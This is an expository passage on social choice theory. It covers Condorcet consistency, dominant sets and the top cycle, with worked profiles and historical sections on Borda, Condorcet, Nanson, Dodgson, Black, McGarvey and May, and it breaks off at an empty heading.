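# Condorcet consistency of social choice correspondences, dominant sets and the top cycle

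## What Condorcet consistency asks of a voting correspondence

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. Its standard problem is an election in which each voter ranks several options and a rule picks a winner from the rankings. Majority voting is the obvious rule for two options, but there are many possible rules for three or more, and theorists compare them by the general conditions they satisfy. One of the oldest of these conditions is Condorcet consistency, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who wrote on elections in 1785. It requires a rule to elect any option that would beat each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote.

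A Condorcet winner does not always exist, because majority preferences can form a cycle, and much of the theory concerns what a rule should do then. One proposal is to look for a dominant set, a group of options that each defeat every option outside the group. Every election has at least one dominant set, and the smallest is called the top cycle.

### Rankings, margins and majorities

The finite set of alternatives is A, and it has m members. Each voter submits a strict ranking of A, with no ties. The string abc stands for the ranking with a first, b second and c third. A profile R is the list of all the voters' rankings.

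For two alternatives x and y, suppose each voter supports whichever of them they rank higher. The majority margin g(x,y) is then x's votes less y's votes, so g(y,x) = −g(x,y). We say that x beats y if g(x,y) > 0, ties with y if g(x,y) = 0, and weakly beats y if g(x,y) ≥ 0. The majority relation specifies who beats whom and who ties, but not the size of the margins. An odd number of voters with strict rankings cannot split evenly over a pair, so there are no ties. Theorists call a majority relation without ties a tournament, after round-robin competitions in which no match ends in a draw.

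A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative. There is at most one, because if x and y were both Condorcet winners, g(x,y) and g(y,x) would both be positive, which is impossible since each is the negative of the other. A Condorcet loser is an alternative that every other alternative beats, and by the same argument there is at most one.

Neither need exist. Take three voters with the rankings abc, cab and bca. Two of the three rank a above b, two rank b above c, and two rank c above a, so every alternative beats one rival and loses to the other. The majority relation is a cycle even though each voter's ranking is transitive, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. The majorities in such a cycle can be very large. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), in the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, describe ten voters and ten alternatives, where each voter's ranking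 comes from the previous voter's by moving the bottom alternative to the top. Whichever alternative wins, there is another that nine of the ten voters prefer to it.

A slightly larger profile is useful because it contains a cycle along with some less symmetrical features. Start from the three rankings above, insert a fourth alternative d directly below c in each, and put a fifth, e, at the bottom:

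- voter 1: abcde
- voter 2: cdabe
- voter 3: bcdae

The voters' rankings of a, b and c relative to each other have not changed, so a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 3 rank b above d, so b beats d. Voters 2 and 3 rank d above a, so d beats a. All three voters rank c above d and put e last. The table gives the majority margin of the row alternative over the column alternative.

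| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| **b** | −1 | – | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **c** | 1 | −1 | – | 3 | 3 |
| **d** | 1 | −1 | −3 | – | 3 |
| **e** | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | – |

A Condorcet winner would have a row with only positive entries. No alternative has such a row, since a loses to c and d, b loses to a, c loses to b, and d loses to b and c. The row for e has only negative entries, so e is the Condorcet loser. Alternative d beats a even though no voter ranks d first and every voter prefers c to d.

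### Why a rule may return several winners

A social choice correspondence (SCC) is a function f that assigns to every profile R a non-empty subset f(R) of A, called the choice set. Basic fairness requires allowing choice sets with more than one alternative, even when a single winner is needed, as in a mayoral election.

Anonymity and neutrality are two standard fairness conditions. Anonymity means that exchanging two voters' ballots never changes the outcome. Neutrality means that renaming the alternatives on every ballot renames them in the outcome in the same way. Suppose there are two voters and two alternatives, and one voter submits ab while the other submits ba. Swapping the names a and b on both ballots has the same effect as exchanging the ballots. Anonymity therefore requires the choice set to stay the same, while neutrality requires a and b to trade places in it. Neither {a} nor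 {b} satisfies both conditions, so the choice set must be {a,b}.

The three-voter cycle produces the same effect. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a turns the profile abc, cab, bca into itself with the voters shuffled, so a fair rule that returns any one of the three alternatives must return them all. Adding alternatives that every voter ranks below these three does not break the tie if the rule is Pareto-optimal, meaning that it never returns an alternative when all voters prefer some other one to it. Brandt and colleagues give the general result, which the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1983. If the number of voters is divisible by some whole number from 2 to m, every anonymous, neutral and Pareto-optimal rule returns more than one winner for some profile. This applies to nine voters and four alternatives, because 3 divides 9. With seven voters and five alternatives, no whole number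 from 2 to 5 divides 7, and some rule with all three properties always names a single winner.

Tie-breaking is a separate matter. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, treat the choice set as a shortlist from which a lottery, a chairperson, a committee or some other procedure independent of the voters' rankings will pick. Some American states settle tied elections by lot, the Vice President breaks ties in the US Senate, and French electoral law favours the older candidate. A casting vote gives the chairperson more power than the other voters, favouring the older candidate treats candidates unequally, and a lottery leaves the final result to chance. Fishburn (1973), in *The Theory of Social Choice*, left tie-breaking out because this allowed a more general analysis of group decisions.

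Fishburn called a set-valued rule a social choice function, as do many later writers, but others keep that name for rules that always return one winner and call the rest correspondences. Some definitions fix the list of voters. Brandt and Lederer define a single SCC over all finite electorates, so they can study what happens when voters join or two electorates merge.

### Three readings of the condition

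Condorcet's requirement has an obvious meaning when a rule always selects a single winner, but it could mean at least three things when the outcome is a set.

The usual one is also the one that the plain term "Condorcet-consistent" denotes. An SCC f is Condorcet-consistent if, for every profile R and every alternative x,

g(x,y) > 0 for all y in A other than x implies f(R) = {x}.

A voting correspondence is Condorcet-consistent if, whenever a Condorcet winner exists, it selects that alternative and no other. Brandt and colleagues define the term this way and use "Condorcet extension" as a synonym, because such a rule extends pairwise majority voting to profiles where majority voting alone gives no winner. *The River Method* (2025) uses the same definition and shows that its new voting rule, River, is Condorcet-consistent.

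A laxer condition, which we can call weak Condorcet consistency, requires only that x belong to f(R) whenever x is the Condorcet winner. The rule that returns all of A for every profile satisfies it, even though that rule ignores the ballots and also chooses any Condorcet loser. Under the weak condition, the Condorcet winner can still lose a tie-break. If a fair lottery decides among five chosen alternatives, the Condorcet winner is elected with probability 1/5, whereas requiring f(R) = {x} leaves no tie to break.

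The two readings also behave differently when one rule is more selective than another. An SCC f refines g, and g coarsens f, if f(R) is a subset of g(R) for every profile R. If g is Condorcet-consistent, so is every refinement of g, because the only non-empty subset of {x} is {x} itself. A coarsening of g may not be, because it can add alternatives alongside x. Every coarsening inherits weak Condorcet-consistency, but a refinement may lose it by dropping x. *The River Method* uses the result for refinements to prove that River is Condorcet-consistent, since River refines Split Cycle, an existing Condorcet-consistent rule.

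The most demanding version, strong Condorcet consistency, requires an SCC f to satisfy f(R) = {x} if and only if x is the Condorcet winner in R. The rule must therefore return at least two alternatives whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Brandt and Lederer use this condition as a step towards their results on strategic voting. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) uses it in a long case analysis to rule out single winners profile by profile.

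The case for the two-way condition is that if x is not the Condorcet winner, at least half of the voters rank some y above x, and electing x alone overrides them. The drawback is that the condition makes rules less decisive. Suppose four voters submit abc, three submit bca and two submit cab. Then a beats b by six votes to three, b beats c by seven to two, and c beats a by five to four. One could reasonably argue that a has the best claim because its only defeat is by a single vote, and some well-known rules use the size of the margins in this way. A strongly Condorcet-consistent rule still cannot elect a alone. For this reason the two-way condition has not become part of the ordinary definition, and it is probably best seen as a separate requirement of caution when majorities conflict.

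Each reading implies the weaker ones, and three simple rules show that no two readings are equivalent when there are at least three alternatives. The last rule in the table is known as the Condorcet rule.

| Rule | Weakly Condorcet-consistent | Condorcet-consistent | Strongly Condorcet-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always return A | yes | no | no |
| Return the Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise voter 1's favourite | yes | yes | no |
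| Return the Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise A | yes | yes | yes |

Terminology varies between papers, mostly because they treat majority ties differently, so their definitions are worth checking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) calls a rule "weakly Condorcet-consistent" if it includes every alternative that no other beats. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, call a choice function "Condorcet" if it returns exactly the set of such alternatives whenever there are any. Without majority ties, only a Condorcet winner is unbeaten, so the first definition reduces to the membership reading and the second to the f(R) = {x} reading.

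### Profiles without a Condorcet winner

Condorcet-consistency constrains a rule only at profiles with a Condorcet winner, and how many rules satisfy it depends heavily on the number of alternatives. With two alternatives and three voters, there are eight profiles of strict rankings and three possible choice sets for each, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 different SCCs. All eight profiles have a Condorcet winner, so majority rule is the only Condorcet-consistent SCC. With three alternatives and three voters, there are 216 profiles, of which 204 have a Condorcet winner and 12 are cycles. A Condorcet-consistent SCC can choose any of seven sets at each cycle, so there are 7¹² such SCCs, nearly fourteen billion.

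Most of these treat voters or alternatives unequally. Anonymity and neutrality together cut the fourteen billion down to one, because by the renaming argument a rule that satisfies both must return all three alternatives in a cycle. But that depends on the symmetry of the small case. In the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, no renaming of the alternatives recovers the same three ballots, except the one that leaves every name unchanged. Anonymity and neutrality therefore force no ties, and a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies both could return any of the 31 non-empty subsets of A. The Condorcet rule returns all five alternatives. Copeland's rule, which ranks alternatives by the number of rivals they beat minus the number they lose to, returns {b,c}. Another rule returns the Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise the Condorcet loser if there is one, and otherwise the whole of A. It is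 anonymous, neutral and Condorcet-consistent, but here it elects e, which all three voters rank last.

Nobody proposes that last rule, but it shows that even the standard form of Condorcet consistency does not guarantee sensible choices when there is no Condorcet winner, so further conditions are needed. Barberà and Bossert (2023), in *Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers*, add the requirement that a rule never return a Condorcet loser. This excludes the rule that elects e but does not help choose among a, b, c and d. Young and Levenglick made the general complaint in 1977 that Condorcet's principle leaves it unclear which alternative to choose when none beats all the others.

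Barberà and Bossert regard Condorcet consistency as "in essence, universally accepted" but describe the profiles on which it gives no guidance as frequent. Brandt and Lederer cite studies finding that the overwhelming majority of real elections have a Condorcet winner. Both can be right, because how often a Condorcet winner exists depends heavily on the number of voters. With two voters, x beats y only if both prefer x, so a Condorcet winner exists only if they share a favourite. In small committees, even splits on some pair are common. Among thousands of voters exact ties are rare, so an election without a Condorcet winner almost always has a majority cycle.

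## Borda, Condorcet and the rules of the nineteenth century, 1781 to 1882

### Borda's count

Jean-Charles de Borda, a French naval officer and mathematician, presented a new method of election to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in June 1770. The Academy printed it only in 1784, in its volume for 1781. Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, began with a fault in plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. Suppose 21 voters have these rankings:

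- 1 voter: abc
- 7 voters: acb
- 7 voters: bca
- 6 voters: cba

In Borda's example with 21 voters, plurality voting elects a with eight votes, against seven for b and six for c. But the other thirteen voters all prefer both b and c to a, so a is the Condorcet loser. Borda compared b and c to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a weaker third.

His remedy was to have voters rank all the candidates and to award points for each place, with equal steps between places. He argued that a ranking shows only the order, so there is no reason to suppose that a voter's second choice lies nearer to the first than to the third. He also argued that since voters are equal, a given place must be worth the same on every ballot. The usual scale gives 0 points for last place, 1 for the next and so on up to m − 1 for first. On this scale c scores 26, b scores 21 and a scores 16, the reverse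 of the plurality order.

Borda also showed that these scores can be computed from pairwise votes. An alternative earns one point on a ballot for each alternative below it, so its total is the number of votes it would receive in all its one-on-one contests together. In the example c gets 13 votes against a and 13 against b, which makes 26. With n voters, x gets (n + g(x,y))/2 votes against y, so its Borda score is

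B(x) = n(m − 1)/2 + ½ Σ g(x,y), summing over all y other than x.

The first term is the average score of all the alternatives, so an alternative scores above average exactly when its margins add up to a positive number. Borda's rule elects the alternative with the largest sum. A Condorcet loser has only negative margins, so it always scores below average and cannot win. A scoring rule awards fixed points for each place, and according to *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026), Borda's is the only one that never elects a Condorcet loser.

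### Condorcet's objection

Condorcet was the Academy's permanent secretary and arranged for the printing of Borda's paper. His own *Essai* of 1785 discussed Borda's method without naming him, calling him only "a celebrated Geometer" (translated in Barnett 2021, *The French Connection*). Condorcet praised the method's simplicity and acknowledged that well-chosen point values would avoid many of the errors of plurality voting. But he objected that it could still reject a candidate whom majorities preferred to each of the others, and he gave an example with 81 voters.

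Let a first place be worth s₁ points, a second place s₂ and a third place s₃, where s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃. The table shows how each group of voters affects the contest between a and b.

| Voters | Ranking | Points each ballot adds to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | abc | s₁ − s₂ for a |
| 1 | acb | s₁ − s₃ for a |
| 10 | cab | s₂ − s₃ for a |
| 29 | bac | s₁ − s₂ for b |
| 10 | bca | s₁ − s₃ for b |
| 1 | cba | s₂ − s₃ for b |

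The first three groups make 41 voters who prefer a to b, against 40 who prefer b to a. Alternative a also beats c by 60 to 21, so a is the Condorcet winner. But a has 31 first places, 39 second and 11 third, while b has 39 first, 31 second and 11 third. The difference between their scores is

(39s₁ + 31s₂ + 11s₃) − (31s₁ + 39s₂ + 11s₃) = 8(s₁ − s₂).

b outscores a whenever a first place earns more points than a second. With Borda's values, b has 109 points, a has 101 and c has 33.

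The ten cab voters and the ten bca voters cause the upset. They cancel out in the vote between a and b, but each bca voter puts c between the two and so gives b a lead of s₁ − s₃, while each cab voter gives a a lead of only s₂ − s₃. In a paper of 1788 Condorcet complained that the points method lets comparisons with the third candidate affect the judgement between the other two. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, sees this as a forerunner of the independence condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow made famous in 1951. A defender of Borda could reply that b beats c by 69 to 12, a wider margin than a's over c, and that a beats b by only one vote. This is a reasonable defence of b, but it means rejecting Condorcet's principle rather than reconciling Borda's count with it.

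The example shows that no scoring rule is Condorcet-consistent when there are three or more alternatives. If there are more than three, let all 81 voters rank the extra ones below a, b and c. Then a is still the Condorcet winner, and the difference between the scores of b and a is still 8(s₁ − s₂). When s₁ > s₂, b outscores a, and when s₁ = s₂, the two tie, so the rule cannot return {a} in either case.

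A rule that ties the Condorcet winner with another alternative can still be weakly Condorcet consistent, which requires only that the Condorcet winner be among those chosen. A smaller profile rules out nearly all the remaining rules. Suppose the top k places are worth the same, with k at least 2, and the next place is worth less. Two voters rank a first and b second, and a third ranks b first and a in place k + 1. Alternative a is the Condorcet winner because two of the three voters rank it first, but b scores higher because it gets full points from all three voters and a from only two. The only scoring rule that always includes the Condorcet winner is therefore the one that gives every place the same value and so always returns all of A.

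### Are majorities probably right?

Condorcet based his case for his principle on probability. He supposed that voters are judging which option best serves the common good, and that each is more often right than wrong. Young gives an example with two options and 100 voters, each independently right with probability 0.6. If 55 choose a and 45 choose b, that split is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times more likely if a is the better option than if b is. With no other reason to favour either, the majority's choice is more likely to be the better option.

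Young's version of the model, for three or more alternatives, assumes that there is a true ranking. For every pair, each voter picks the truly better alternative with the same probability p > ½, independently of other voters and other pairs. The support of a ranking is the number of pairwise votes that agree with it. The observed votes are more probable under a true ranking with higher support, so the maximum likelihood ranking is the one with the greatest support.

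In one of Condorcet's own examples, the majorities among 60 voters form a cycle: 33 prefer a to b, 42 prefer b to c and 35 prefer c to a, leaving minorities of 27, 18 and 25. The ranking abc has support 33 + 42 + 25 = 100, while bca has 42 + 35 + 27 = 104, the highest of the six possible rankings. Choosing bca breaks the cycle at its narrowest majority, a over b. Condorcet had this rule for three alternatives, but Young thinks he became confused when he tried to extend it to more. Choosing the ranking with the greatest support, for any number of alternatives, is now known as Kemeny's rule.

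A Condorcet winner x always comes first in the most likely ranking. Suppose some ranking placed x immediately below y. Swapping the two would change only the votes counted for that pair, and since a majority prefers x to y, the ranking's support would rise, so the original ranking was not the most likely. However, the purpose of an election is usually to find the best alternative, and the top of the most likely ranking need not be the alternative most likely to be best. Young pointed this out in 1988 and observed that Borda's rule sometimes gives the better estimate.

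The 81-voter profile is an example. The probability that a is best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings with a on top. If all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a ranking with support s is proportional to qˢ, where q = p/(1 − p).

| Ranking | Support |
|---|---|
| abc | 170 |
| acb | 113 |
| bac | 169 |
| bca | 130 |
| cab | 74 |
| cba | 73 |

Alternative a is more likely than b to be best if q¹⁷⁰ + q¹¹³ is greater than q¹⁶⁹ + q¹³⁰. When p is 0.6, the first term on each side dominates and a is about one and a half times as likely as b. When p is 0.51, the extra support for bca over acb matters more, and b is slightly more likely. The two are equally likely when p is about 0.515.

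The same thing happens in general. When p is close to ½, q is close to 1 and qˢ is approximately 1 + s(q − 1), so the probability that x is best depends on the total support of the rankings that put x first. The support of each such ranking includes all the votes x receives against its rivals, and the number of these votes is x's Borda score. The votes between the other alternatives contribute the same total for every x, because half of the rankings with x first have any given pair in one order and half in the other. So for p close enough to ½, the most likely best alternative is Borda's winner.

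This damages Condorcet's argument less when the electorate is larger. With ten times as many voters in the same proportions, b would be more likely to be the right choice only if p were below about 0.5015. Borda's advantage is therefore mostly confined to small groups of poor judges. A more serious limit is that the argument assumes there is a correct answer. Young thinks this assumption is often reasonable, as when central bankers share a goal and disagree about the means, but accepts that many disagreements come from differing values. In those cases Condorcet's principle has to rest on the claim that a majority should not be overruled.

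### Nanson's eliminations

In 1882 the Melbourne mathematician Edward Nanson reconciled Borda's scores with Condorcet's principle by using the scores only to eliminate candidates. The method in his *Cases of More than Three Candidates* excludes every candidate whose Borda score is not above the average, recomputes the scores among the remaining candidates, and repeats until one is left.

Nanson proved that this can never exclude a Condorcet winner x. Suppose n voters rank the k remaining alternatives. Each voter gives out 0 + 1 + … + (k − 1) = k(k − 1)/2 points, so the average score is n(k − 1)/2. The score of x is the sum of its votes against the k − 1 others. Since x beats each of them, it gets more than n/2 votes against each, so its score is greater than n(k − 1)/2. In every round, x is therefore above average and some other alternative must be below average. Each round removes at least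 one rival until only x remains, so the rule returns {x}, as Condorcet consistency requires.

In the 81-voter profile, the average score is 81 points, so c, with 33, is eliminated. Then a beats b by 41 to 40. Borda's method elected b because of c's position on the ballots, whereas Nanson's removes c before comparing a and b. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet loser scores below average in the first round and is eliminated. Nanson also proved more generally that the winner always comes from the smallest dominant set.

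Later authors have altered the rule, sometimes without noticing. *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (2011) describes Nanson's rule as excluding only candidates below the average score, but Nanson also excluded those exactly at the average. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) distinguishes the two versions and calls the one that keeps average candidates the strict Nanson rule. A third rule, which Baldwin proposed in 1926, excludes only the candidate with the lowest score in each round. All three are Condorcet-consistent, because a Condorcet winner's score is always strictly above average, so none of them excludes it.

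These rules can disagree when there is no Condorcet winner. In the three-voter profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, the Borda scores are 7 for a, 8 for b, 9 for c, 6 for d and 0 for e, with an average of 6. Nanson's original rule excludes d and e, which leaves a, b and c in a cycle with equal scores, so they tie. The strict version excludes only e, the one candidate below the average. In the next round a and d are below average, and b then beats c by two votes to one, so b wins alone. Baldwin's rule removes e, then d, and ends in the same three-way tie as the original.

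Nanson expected each round to remove about half the candidates, so an election with eight candidates would take about three rounds. But he conceded that his method would be tedious with a very large electorate, and that a rival procedure, which used only one vote per ballot paper in each round, had great practical advantages there.

### Dodgson's changes of votes

Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, had reached Condorcet's principle a few years earlier, apparently without knowing Condorcet's work. His pamphlet *A Method of Taking Votes on More than Two Issues* (1876) proposed rules for elections by a meeting. If no option won an absolute majority, voters would rank them all, and an option that beat every other in pairwise comparisons would be put forward for adoption. If the majorities formed a cycle, the chairman would tell the meeting how many votes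 would have to change for each option to beat every other.

One of Dodgson's examples has 15 voters: four with the ranking adbc, four with bcda, two with cdab, two with cdba, two with dacb and one with dbca. The table gives the number of voters who prefer the row alternative to the column alternative.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| **b** | 7 | – | 9 | 4 |
| **c** | 9 | 6 | – | 8 |
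| **d** | 11 | 11 | 7 | – |

There is no Condorcet winner. Alternative d loses only to c, by 8 to 7, and if one bcda voter swapped c and d, d would be the Condorcet winner. By Dodgson's count, c needs two such changes, b needs five and a needs six. But d has the fewest first places, so repeatedly eliminating the alternative with the fewest would remove d first, then c, and elect a over b by 8 to 7. Dodgson thought d clearly ought to win.

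The rule now named after Dodgson returns the alternatives that need the fewest adjacent swaps to become the Condorcet winner, where an adjacent swap exchanges two neighbouring alternatives on one ballot. Any alternative can become the Condorcet winner this way, since it beats all the others once it is at the top of every ballot. If x is already the Condorcet winner, it needs no swaps. Every other alternative needs at least one, because there cannot be two Condorcet winners on the same ballots. Dodgson's rule therefore returns {x}.

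Dodgson would probably not have endorsed the rule that bears his name. His pamphlet uses the count mainly to criticise other methods and concludes that if a cycle persists after debate there should be "no Election". Brandt, in *Some Remarks on Dodgson's Voting Rule* (2009), notes that Fishburn, who named the rule after Dodgson, thought the name might be a little unfair to him.

Brandt also gives examples of the rule's defects. In one, replacing every voter by three voters with the same ranking changes the winner. The original profile has twelve voters and four alternatives. Alternative a loses only to c, by 4 votes to 8, and needs three swaps to reach a majority of seven. Alternative d loses to a by 5 to 7 and ties with b and c, so it needs two swaps against a and one against each of the others, four in all. Dodgson's rule elects a. After the tripling, a's deficit against c is three times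 as large, and a needs seven swaps. Breaking a tie still takes only one swap, so d needs four against a and one for each tie, six in all, and wins.

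## Majority rule with more than two alternatives, 1948 to 1953 and after

By the 1940s few people remembered the work of Condorcet, Nanson and Dodgson. The Scottish economist Duncan Black arrived at Condorcet's principle independently in a 1948 article on committees. He imagined a committee that votes on every pair of motions and adopts the one, if any, that wins a majority against each of the others. Vlek (2009) points out in *Duncan Black* that Black seems to have wanted a quick way to find this motion rather than a comparison of voting rules. But his method relied on a condition that guarantees such a motion exists.

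### Single-peaked preferences

Suppose the alternatives can be arranged from left to right in a natural order, as amounts of money can. A voter's ranking is single-peaked if, whenever two alternatives lie on the same side of the voter's favourite, the voter prefers the nearer one. A profile is single-peaked if every ranking is single-peaked with respect to the same order. The condition does not restrict how voters compare alternatives on opposite sides of their favourite.

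For example, five committee members must choose a budget of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 thousand pounds, and their favourites are 10, 10, 20, 40 and 50. The median favourite is 20. In a vote between 20 and 10, the members who favour 20, 40 and 50 choose 20, because 10 is further below their favourites. In a vote between 20 and any larger budget, the two members who favour 10 and the one who favours 20 choose 20. So 20 gets at least three votes out of five in every contest and is the Condorcet winner, although plurality voting would choose 10.

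The same argument works for any odd number n of voters. If x is the median favourite and y lies to its left, at least (n + 1)/2 voters have their favourite at x or further right, and all of them prefer x to y. The case where y lies to the right is symmetrical. With an even number of voters there are two middle favourites. If they coincide, that alternative is the Condorcet winner. If they differ, they tie with each other and no alternative beats either, so Black left the decision to the committee's chair.

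Single-peakedness also rules out majority cycles when the number of voters is odd. A single-peaked profile stays single-peaked when alternatives are deleted, so every subset of the alternatives has a Condorcet winner. The alternatives in a cycle have no Condorcet winner, because each loses to another. The profile abc, cab, bca has a majority cycle, so it is not single-peaked in any order. A voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three alternatives last, but here each alternative comes last on one ballot.

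Black expected the condition to hold for numerical questions such as the legal school-leaving age. It can fail even there, for instance if some members would rather fund a project fully or not at all than fund half of it. It is also hard to apply when the options differ in several respects. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's result does not extend to candidates who differ in more than one dimension. They give conditions under which the mean voter's favourite cannot be beaten, but only if a challenger needs a 64% majority.

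A Condorcet winner can exist without single-peaked preferences. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, gives the profile abcd, adbc, acdb. All three voters rank a first, so a is the Condorcet winner. The preferences are not single-peaked because b, c and d each come last on one ballot. These three alternatives also form a majority cycle.

### Black's rule

Black knew that a committee might have no winning motion, and thought this "by no means exceptional". In a 1958 book he proposed electing the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the alternative with the highest Borda score. This rule is Condorcet-consistent by construction. It elects a in the 81-voter profile that Condorcet used to argue against Borda's rule, and c in the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, which has no Condorcet winner.

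The weakness of the rule is that the Borda score takes no account of the majorities that prevented a Condorcet winner. Take nine voters with these rankings:

- 2 voters: abcde
- 1 voter each: bcade, cabde, adebc, bdeca, cdeab, deabc, decba

Alternative a beats b by 6 to 3, b beats c by 6 to 3, and c beats a by 5 to 4. Each of the three also beats d and e by 5 to 4. There is no Condorcet winner, so Black's rule elects the alternative with the highest Borda score. The scores are 21 for d, 20 for a, 19 for b, 18 for c and 12 for e, so d wins even though it loses to a, b and c. Nine of d's points come from every voter ranking it above e. Nanson's rule removes c and e in its first round and then elects a, which beats both b and d. One may fairly ask why Black's rule should rely on Borda scores here when it ignores them if there is a Condorcet winner.

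### Every majority pattern can occur

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, showed that any pattern of pairwise wins and ties among the alternatives is the majority relation of some profile of strict rankings.

The proof builds the profile pair by pair, as Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, explain. For every pair in which a is to beat b, add two voters, where x₁, …, xₖ are the remaining alternatives:

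- a, b, x₁, x₂, …, xₖ
- xₖ, …, x₂, x₁, a, b

For each pair in which a is to beat b, the construction uses two voters who both prefer a to b and disagree on every other pair. They raise the margin of a over b by two and leave all other margins unchanged. Pairs that are to tie need no voters. The construction uses at most m(m − 1) voters for m alternatives. To make a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, it uses the six rankings abc, cab, bca, abc, cab and bca, which are two copies of Condorcet's three-voter cycle. If there are no ties, adding one voter with any ranking makes the number of voters odd without reversing a majority, since every margin is at least two.

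The theorem matters most for majoritarian rules, those that depend only on the majority relation. Such a rule must specify a choice set for every possible pattern of wins and ties, because some electorate produces each of them. The theorem also means that any result about abstract tournaments applies to elections. Majoritarian rules ignore the size of majorities, which can be a drawback. When four voters submit abc, three bca and two cab, a's only defeat is by one vote, but every neutral majoritarian rule must return all three alternatives, because the majority relation is the same as in the three-voter cycle.

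McGarvey's theorem assumes that the electorate can be as large as necessary. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, recall that later work reduced the sufficient number of voters from m(m − 1) to the order of m/log m, which grows without limit. Small committees therefore cannot produce every pattern. Three voters can produce every tournament on seven alternatives but not every one on eight. Five voters can produce every tournament on twelve alternatives but not every one on 22, according to Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*. They also show that five voters cannot produce a highly regular tournament in which each of 23 alternatives beats exactly eleven others, a case that six weeks of earlier computation had left unresolved. McGarvey's construction produces it with 506 voters. An impossibility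 theorem whose proof needs such a pattern may not apply to a small committee.

### May's theorem for two alternatives

In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Voters may be indifferent between the alternatives x and y, and the outcome may be a tie. Positive responsiveness requires that if x wins or ties and one voter then changes in x's favour, x must win alone.

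Majority rule clearly satisfies them. For the converse, let k be the number of voters who prefer x minus the number who prefer y.

- If k = 0, swapping the names x and y leaves the number of ballots of each kind unchanged, so anonymity and neutrality force a tie, just as they do with one ballot for each alternative.
- If k = 1, make one of x's supporters indifferent. Now k = 0 and the outcome is a tie. Restoring the ballot is a change in x's favour, so x wins alone. Repeating the step gives the same result for k = 2, 3 and so on.
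- If k is negative, neutrality gives the victory to y.

None of the conditions is redundant, because for each one Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, gives a rule that violates it and satisfies the other two. Counting one voter's ballot twice violates anonymity, requiring a two-thirds majority for x violates neutrality, and declaring a tie unless the voters are unanimous violates positive responsiveness.

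May remarked that the general problem reduces to the case of two alternatives, because a group's choices can be built up from its preferences over pairs. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1963 that this follows only if the group's preferences are transitive. If the group chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, these choices do not determine what it should choose from all three. Arrow also doubted that it would be easy to characterise the rules that satisfy May's conditions for more than two alternatives.

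### The extension to many alternatives

Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, extend May's theorem by restricting the profiles. They consider rules that choose from any set of available alternatives. Their version of positive responsiveness applies when a chosen alternative x rises above y on one voter's ballot and the order of the other alternatives stays the same. Then x must still be chosen, y must not be, and no new alternative may enter the choice set.

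Borda's rule satisfies this condition along with anonymity and neutrality, so May's three conditions no longer single out majority rule. The paper therefore adds Nash independence, adapted from a condition in John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. It requires that removing alternatives that were not chosen leave the choice set unchanged. Borda's rule violates it. In an example of Osborne's, three voters submit bac and two submit acb. The Borda scores are 7 for a, 6 for b and 2 for c, so a wins. But if c is removed, b beats a by three votes to two.

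The theorem covers only strict rankings with a Condorcet winner among the available alternatives. On this domain, a rule is anonymous, neutral, fully positively responsive and Nash independent if and only if it returns the Condorcet winner alone. "Fully" means that the responsiveness condition also covers changes by several voters at once. This matters only when the number of voters is even, because a single voter's change can then turn a majority of two into a tie. Such a tie lies outside the domain, so the single-voter condition does not apply to that change.

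The rule that returns the Condorcet winner satisfies the conditions, as is easy to check. Osborne gives a short proof that no other rule does. Let c be the Condorcet winner and suppose a rule that satisfies the conditions chooses some other alternative.

1. The rule must choose at least two alternatives besides c. If it chose only x, or only x and c, then removing everything else would leave the choice unchanged, by Nash independence. But c beats x, so May's theorem requires the choice from {x, c} to be c alone.
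2. Let x and y be two chosen alternatives other than c. One majority prefers c to x and another prefers c to y, and any two majorities share at least one voter. Suppose this voter ranks c above x and x above y. Move y up to just below c. Then c is still the Condorcet winner, and by positive responsiveness y is still chosen, x is not, and nothing new is. The choice set has shrunk but still contains an alternative other than c.
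3. Repeating this step must eventually leave only one chosen alternative other than c, which contradicts step 1.

This is probably the most direct formal argument for Condorcet consistency, since it derives the principle from conditions that do not mention it. As an argument against Borda's rule, it depends entirely on Nash independence. Osborne finds it odd that withdrawing a losing alternative should change the winner. A defender of Borda could reply that the two voters who place c between a and b have told us something about how far apart a and b are. Condorcet and Borda's defenders disagree about the 81-voter profile for the same reason, and the theorem does not resolve that disagreement. It does show that anyone who accepts the other conditions but rejects the Condorcet winner must reject Nash independence.

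### Slightly larger domains

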